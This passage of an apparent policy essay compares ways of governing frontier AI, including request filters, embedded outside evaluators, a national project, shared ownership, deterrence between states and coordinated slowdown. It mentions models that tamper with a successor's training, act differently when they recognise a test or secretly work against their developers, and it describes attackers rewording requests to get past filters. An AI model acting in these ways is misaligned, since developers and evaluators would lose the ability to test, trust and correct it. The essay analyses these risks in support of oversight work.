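A large software company might be in the first row and a hospital with old equipment in the last, so the head start is probably long enough for the organisations that need help least. It could also be shorter than the lag if someone steals the model or misuses their trusted access.

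Staged release also gives the developer a lot of discretion over who gets access first. An American developer's list is unlikely to include a water company in a small country, and for several months everyone on the list has better hacking tools than everyone else. Staged release reduces misuse by the public but slightly raises the danger from insiders.

A longer head start would need China's cooperation, since Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. The US and Chinese governments have some shared interest in this. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. If both countries stopped developers from publishing models above some level of hacking ability, the head start would last as long as the agreement.

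### Can dangerous abilities be held back?

The most common method is to filter requests, but even a good filter makes many mistakes when nearly all users are innocent. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and one in a million comes from someone who wants to do harm. A filter that catches 99% of those and blocks only 0.1% of the rest would still refuse about a million harmless requests a day. An attacker who tried ten different wordings would have about a 10% chance of getting one through, if the filter's mistakes were independent.

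Companies can reduce the harm to innocent users by checking who they are. For example, a model might refuse to discuss how viruses become more contagious unless the user works at a registered laboratory. This works quite well for biology, because few people need that advice. It works less well for hacking, because millions of programmers have good reasons to look for flaws in software, and a request to find one looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it.

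Neither method works on an open-weight model. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. But users can supply it later by training the model further or giving it the relevant documents, and a sufficiently capable model might work out what was missing.

A company that runs its own model can give many people access to it while withholding some abilities, at least for now. But the company's staff may still be able to use those abilities, and nobody outside can see what they do with them.

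### Private developers under outside scrutiny

Several companies could keep training and selling the strongest models while independent evaluators inside those companies monitor the work. The evaluators would tell the companies, the government and the public when there was a reason to stop a model, and the companies and the government could stop it.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge by testing a model. And models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The agents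 that attacked Hugging Face in July were at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught them.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

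In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what would make such evaluations credible. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies, and no payment that depends on what they find. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

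Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

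Anthropic has since given a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR takes no payment for its assessments, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

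OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations doing different work:

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, within agreed limits |
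| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team can freely interview only staff OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's task as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

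Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced, but agrees that the promise remains unmet. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. That would seem to conflict with the open letter's rule against other business ties.

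One of the better terms for an outside evaluator is the right to describe the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't confirm elsewhere, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so, which makes it harder for the company to hide that it withheld something.

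Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputed a former employee's claim that staff were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage staff from talking.

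Investigators can also have too little time. Mother Jones reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The agents may also have shared some of the flaws they were looking for.

The biggest limitation is that evaluators can publish findings, but the company decides what to do about them. Apollo itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on real decisions. A law could help, because a company can't withdraw from it as it can from a voluntary agreement. Illinois has passed an audit law, but a federal rule would be harder to avoid.

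Anthropic proposed such a rule in June 2026, alongside a policy essay by Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the largest developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. An official system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

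Courts can also act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company and perhaps change its behaviour, but it can't help after a catastrophe that nobody survives.

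Outside scrutiny mainly reduces the danger that a company hides misaligned behaviour or secretly trains a model to serve its chief executive. By itself, it does little to stop developers from racing each other, and a weak inspection could make things worse by falsely reassuring people.

### One project

A single organisation could also train the strongest models. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In such a project, the government would decide who could use the results, and only it could stop the work.

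Supporters point out that American companies would no longer race one another, so the project could pause for safety work without losing to a domestic rival. Guards and secrecy rules could also make the models harder to steal. The original Manhattan Project had both, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

The main objection to a national project is that merging the companies removes rivals who might expose or resist a power seizure. Outsiders would also find it harder to inspect a secret military programme than a private firm. And the project may replace a race between companies with one between countries, because China would probably start its own. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the one that started it.

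An international project would avoid some of this if the main powers joined. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Countries have cooperated more easily when less was at stake. In 1964, eleven countries founded Intelsat to run communications satellites. An American company managed the system and held about 61% of it, but important decisions also needed votes from other members.

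Voting rules matter because they determine how many people have to make the same mistake. Take five members who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. As in the previous section, the mistakes may be independent, or 8 of the 10 percentage points may come from a shared error:

| Who has to agree to a launch | Chance of a wrong launch, independent errors | Chance of a wrong launch, mostly shared errors |
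|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 41% | 18% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% |

Requiring a majority vote removes most of the danger if the members of a joint project judge independently. If they all read the same flawed test report, requiring unanimity instead adds almost no protection. Members should therefore run their own tests, even though this duplicates work. A strict voting rule would also delay safe systems, and a member who lost patience might leave and start building alone.

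### Selling shares to the world

Under the Open Global Investment model, which Bostrom proposed in 2025, private companies continue to train and operate the models, but people and governments everywhere can buy shares in those companies. The country where a company is based regulates it and can order it to stop. That country also promises to protect foreign investors' property, so a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia can expect a share of the profits.

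Bostrom argues that this arrangement relies on familiar laws and markets, could begin at once, and would include more of the world than an American government project, though he doesn't claim that it is ideal. It also gives countries that can't build advanced AI something to gain from its success. If Chinese investors owned a tenth of the leading American developer, China would lose money by sabotaging it, though it might still do so if it feared for its safety.

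But people can buy shares only if they have savings. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so if everyone bought shares in proportion to what they own, that half would get about 2% of the profits. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, as Norway's fund does, but the poorest governments have little to invest.

Shareholders would also depend on the host country to keep its promise. The British government owned 44% of the company that ran the Suez Canal when Egypt nationalised it in 1956. Britain and France invaded but failed to regain control of the canal, and the shareholders eventually received some compensation. Foreign investors would have even less chance of enforcing their rights against a country with superintelligence.

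Broad ownership could therefore reduce resentment and the temptation to race, but it would do little to reduce the danger of a power seizure. Small shareholders rarely coordinate well enough to overrule a chief executive, and in some companies they have no votes at all. Broad ownership wouldn't make the models better aligned either, and many owners who want quick profits might press a company to launch sooner.

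### Rivals that deter one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which several states can train powerful AI but each can stop the others. If one state tries to gain a decisive lead, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

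Deterrence would not stop a terrorist who has a copy of a model, so the strategy also includes tracking chips and guarding model weights. Each state would still decide who could use AI within its borders. Deterrence could therefore prevent one state from dominating the world and still leave people unprotected from their own governments.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile attack is easy to recognise, and the country attacked can retaliate afterwards. A state that wants to prevent a rival's superintelligence has to act beforehand, on uncertain evidence. It may not know what is happening in the rival's data centres, and progress there might be too fast for it to respond. Sabotage may also achieve little if the rival keeps copies of the weights elsewhere.

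False alarms are another danger, and even fairly rare ones could account for most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose each of two states has a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line and attacking, and one attack in ten leads to nuclear war. The yearly risk is then about 0.4%, or 7.7% over twenty years. By comparison, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 from all causes.

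AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite worries that it might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks states could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that fears losing its deterrent may act more hastily in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified.

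The strategy's defenders can reply that this danger already exists, since states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves. If so, it makes sense to agree on clear limits and to build data centres far from cities. This is a good argument for making deterrence safer, but a weaker one for relying on it.

### Slowing down together

The four non-military arrangements would all work better with more time. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, for example, lasts four months, but OpenAI began releasing Astra about ten weeks after METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, evaluators may still be studying a model when the company replaces it.

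In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed slowing development in three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies on the pace of progress, then cooperation among governments. By late November, the companies had made the most progress on evaluators, the easiest step because each company can admit them alone. A joint slowdown is harder because companies that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and each would need to know that the others were keeping the agreement.

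ControlAI, a campaign group, thinks this kind of plan targets the wrong thing. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* criticises Amodei's earlier June essay, arguing that surviving superintelligence would require global limits on development, not just on deployment. The objection is strongest for a model that could escape or help with a coup while still inside the company. Having evaluators monitor training partly addresses this, but only if someone can stop the training when they find a problem.

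The global part depends mostly on the United States and China. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May to start talks on AI. At their September meeting in Washington, they also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the talks had begun and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release.

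Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's summary doesn't explain how either country would check compliance, and a person who approves every AI recommendation within seconds isn't really involved in the decision.

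The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and nobody announced a major breakthrough there, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation, and the details of the warning channel still had to be settled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

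The warning channel would be useful even without an agreement to slow down. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. In the deterrence example, halving the number of false alarms would lower the twenty-year risk from 7.7% to 3.9%. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own country's companies report serious incidents to it, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

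### How the five compare

The table compares each arrangement with a world where a few companies race to build the strongest models, sell them to anyone and let no outsider inspect them. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has tried most of these arrangements with advanced AI.

| Arrangement | Misuse | Power seizure | Misalignment | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
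| Staged release | Lower until open-weight models catch up | Slightly higher, because insiders have stronger tools | Little change | Little change |
| Private developers with outside evaluators | Slightly lower | Lower if evaluators can see secret training and use | Lower if their findings can stop a launch | Little change unless all developers face the same rules |
| One project | Lower if it keeps the models secure | Much higher if national, less so if several countries share control | Lower if it uses the extra time well, but one failure may be enough | Lower among its members, perhaps higher with outsiders |
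| Open Global Investment | Little change | Little change | Little change, or higher if owners want quick profits | Slightly lower between countries |
| Deterrence between states | Little change without controls on chips and weights | Lower for world domination, unchanged within each country | Lower if it stops reckless projects in time | Lower if threats are believable, but with a risk of war |
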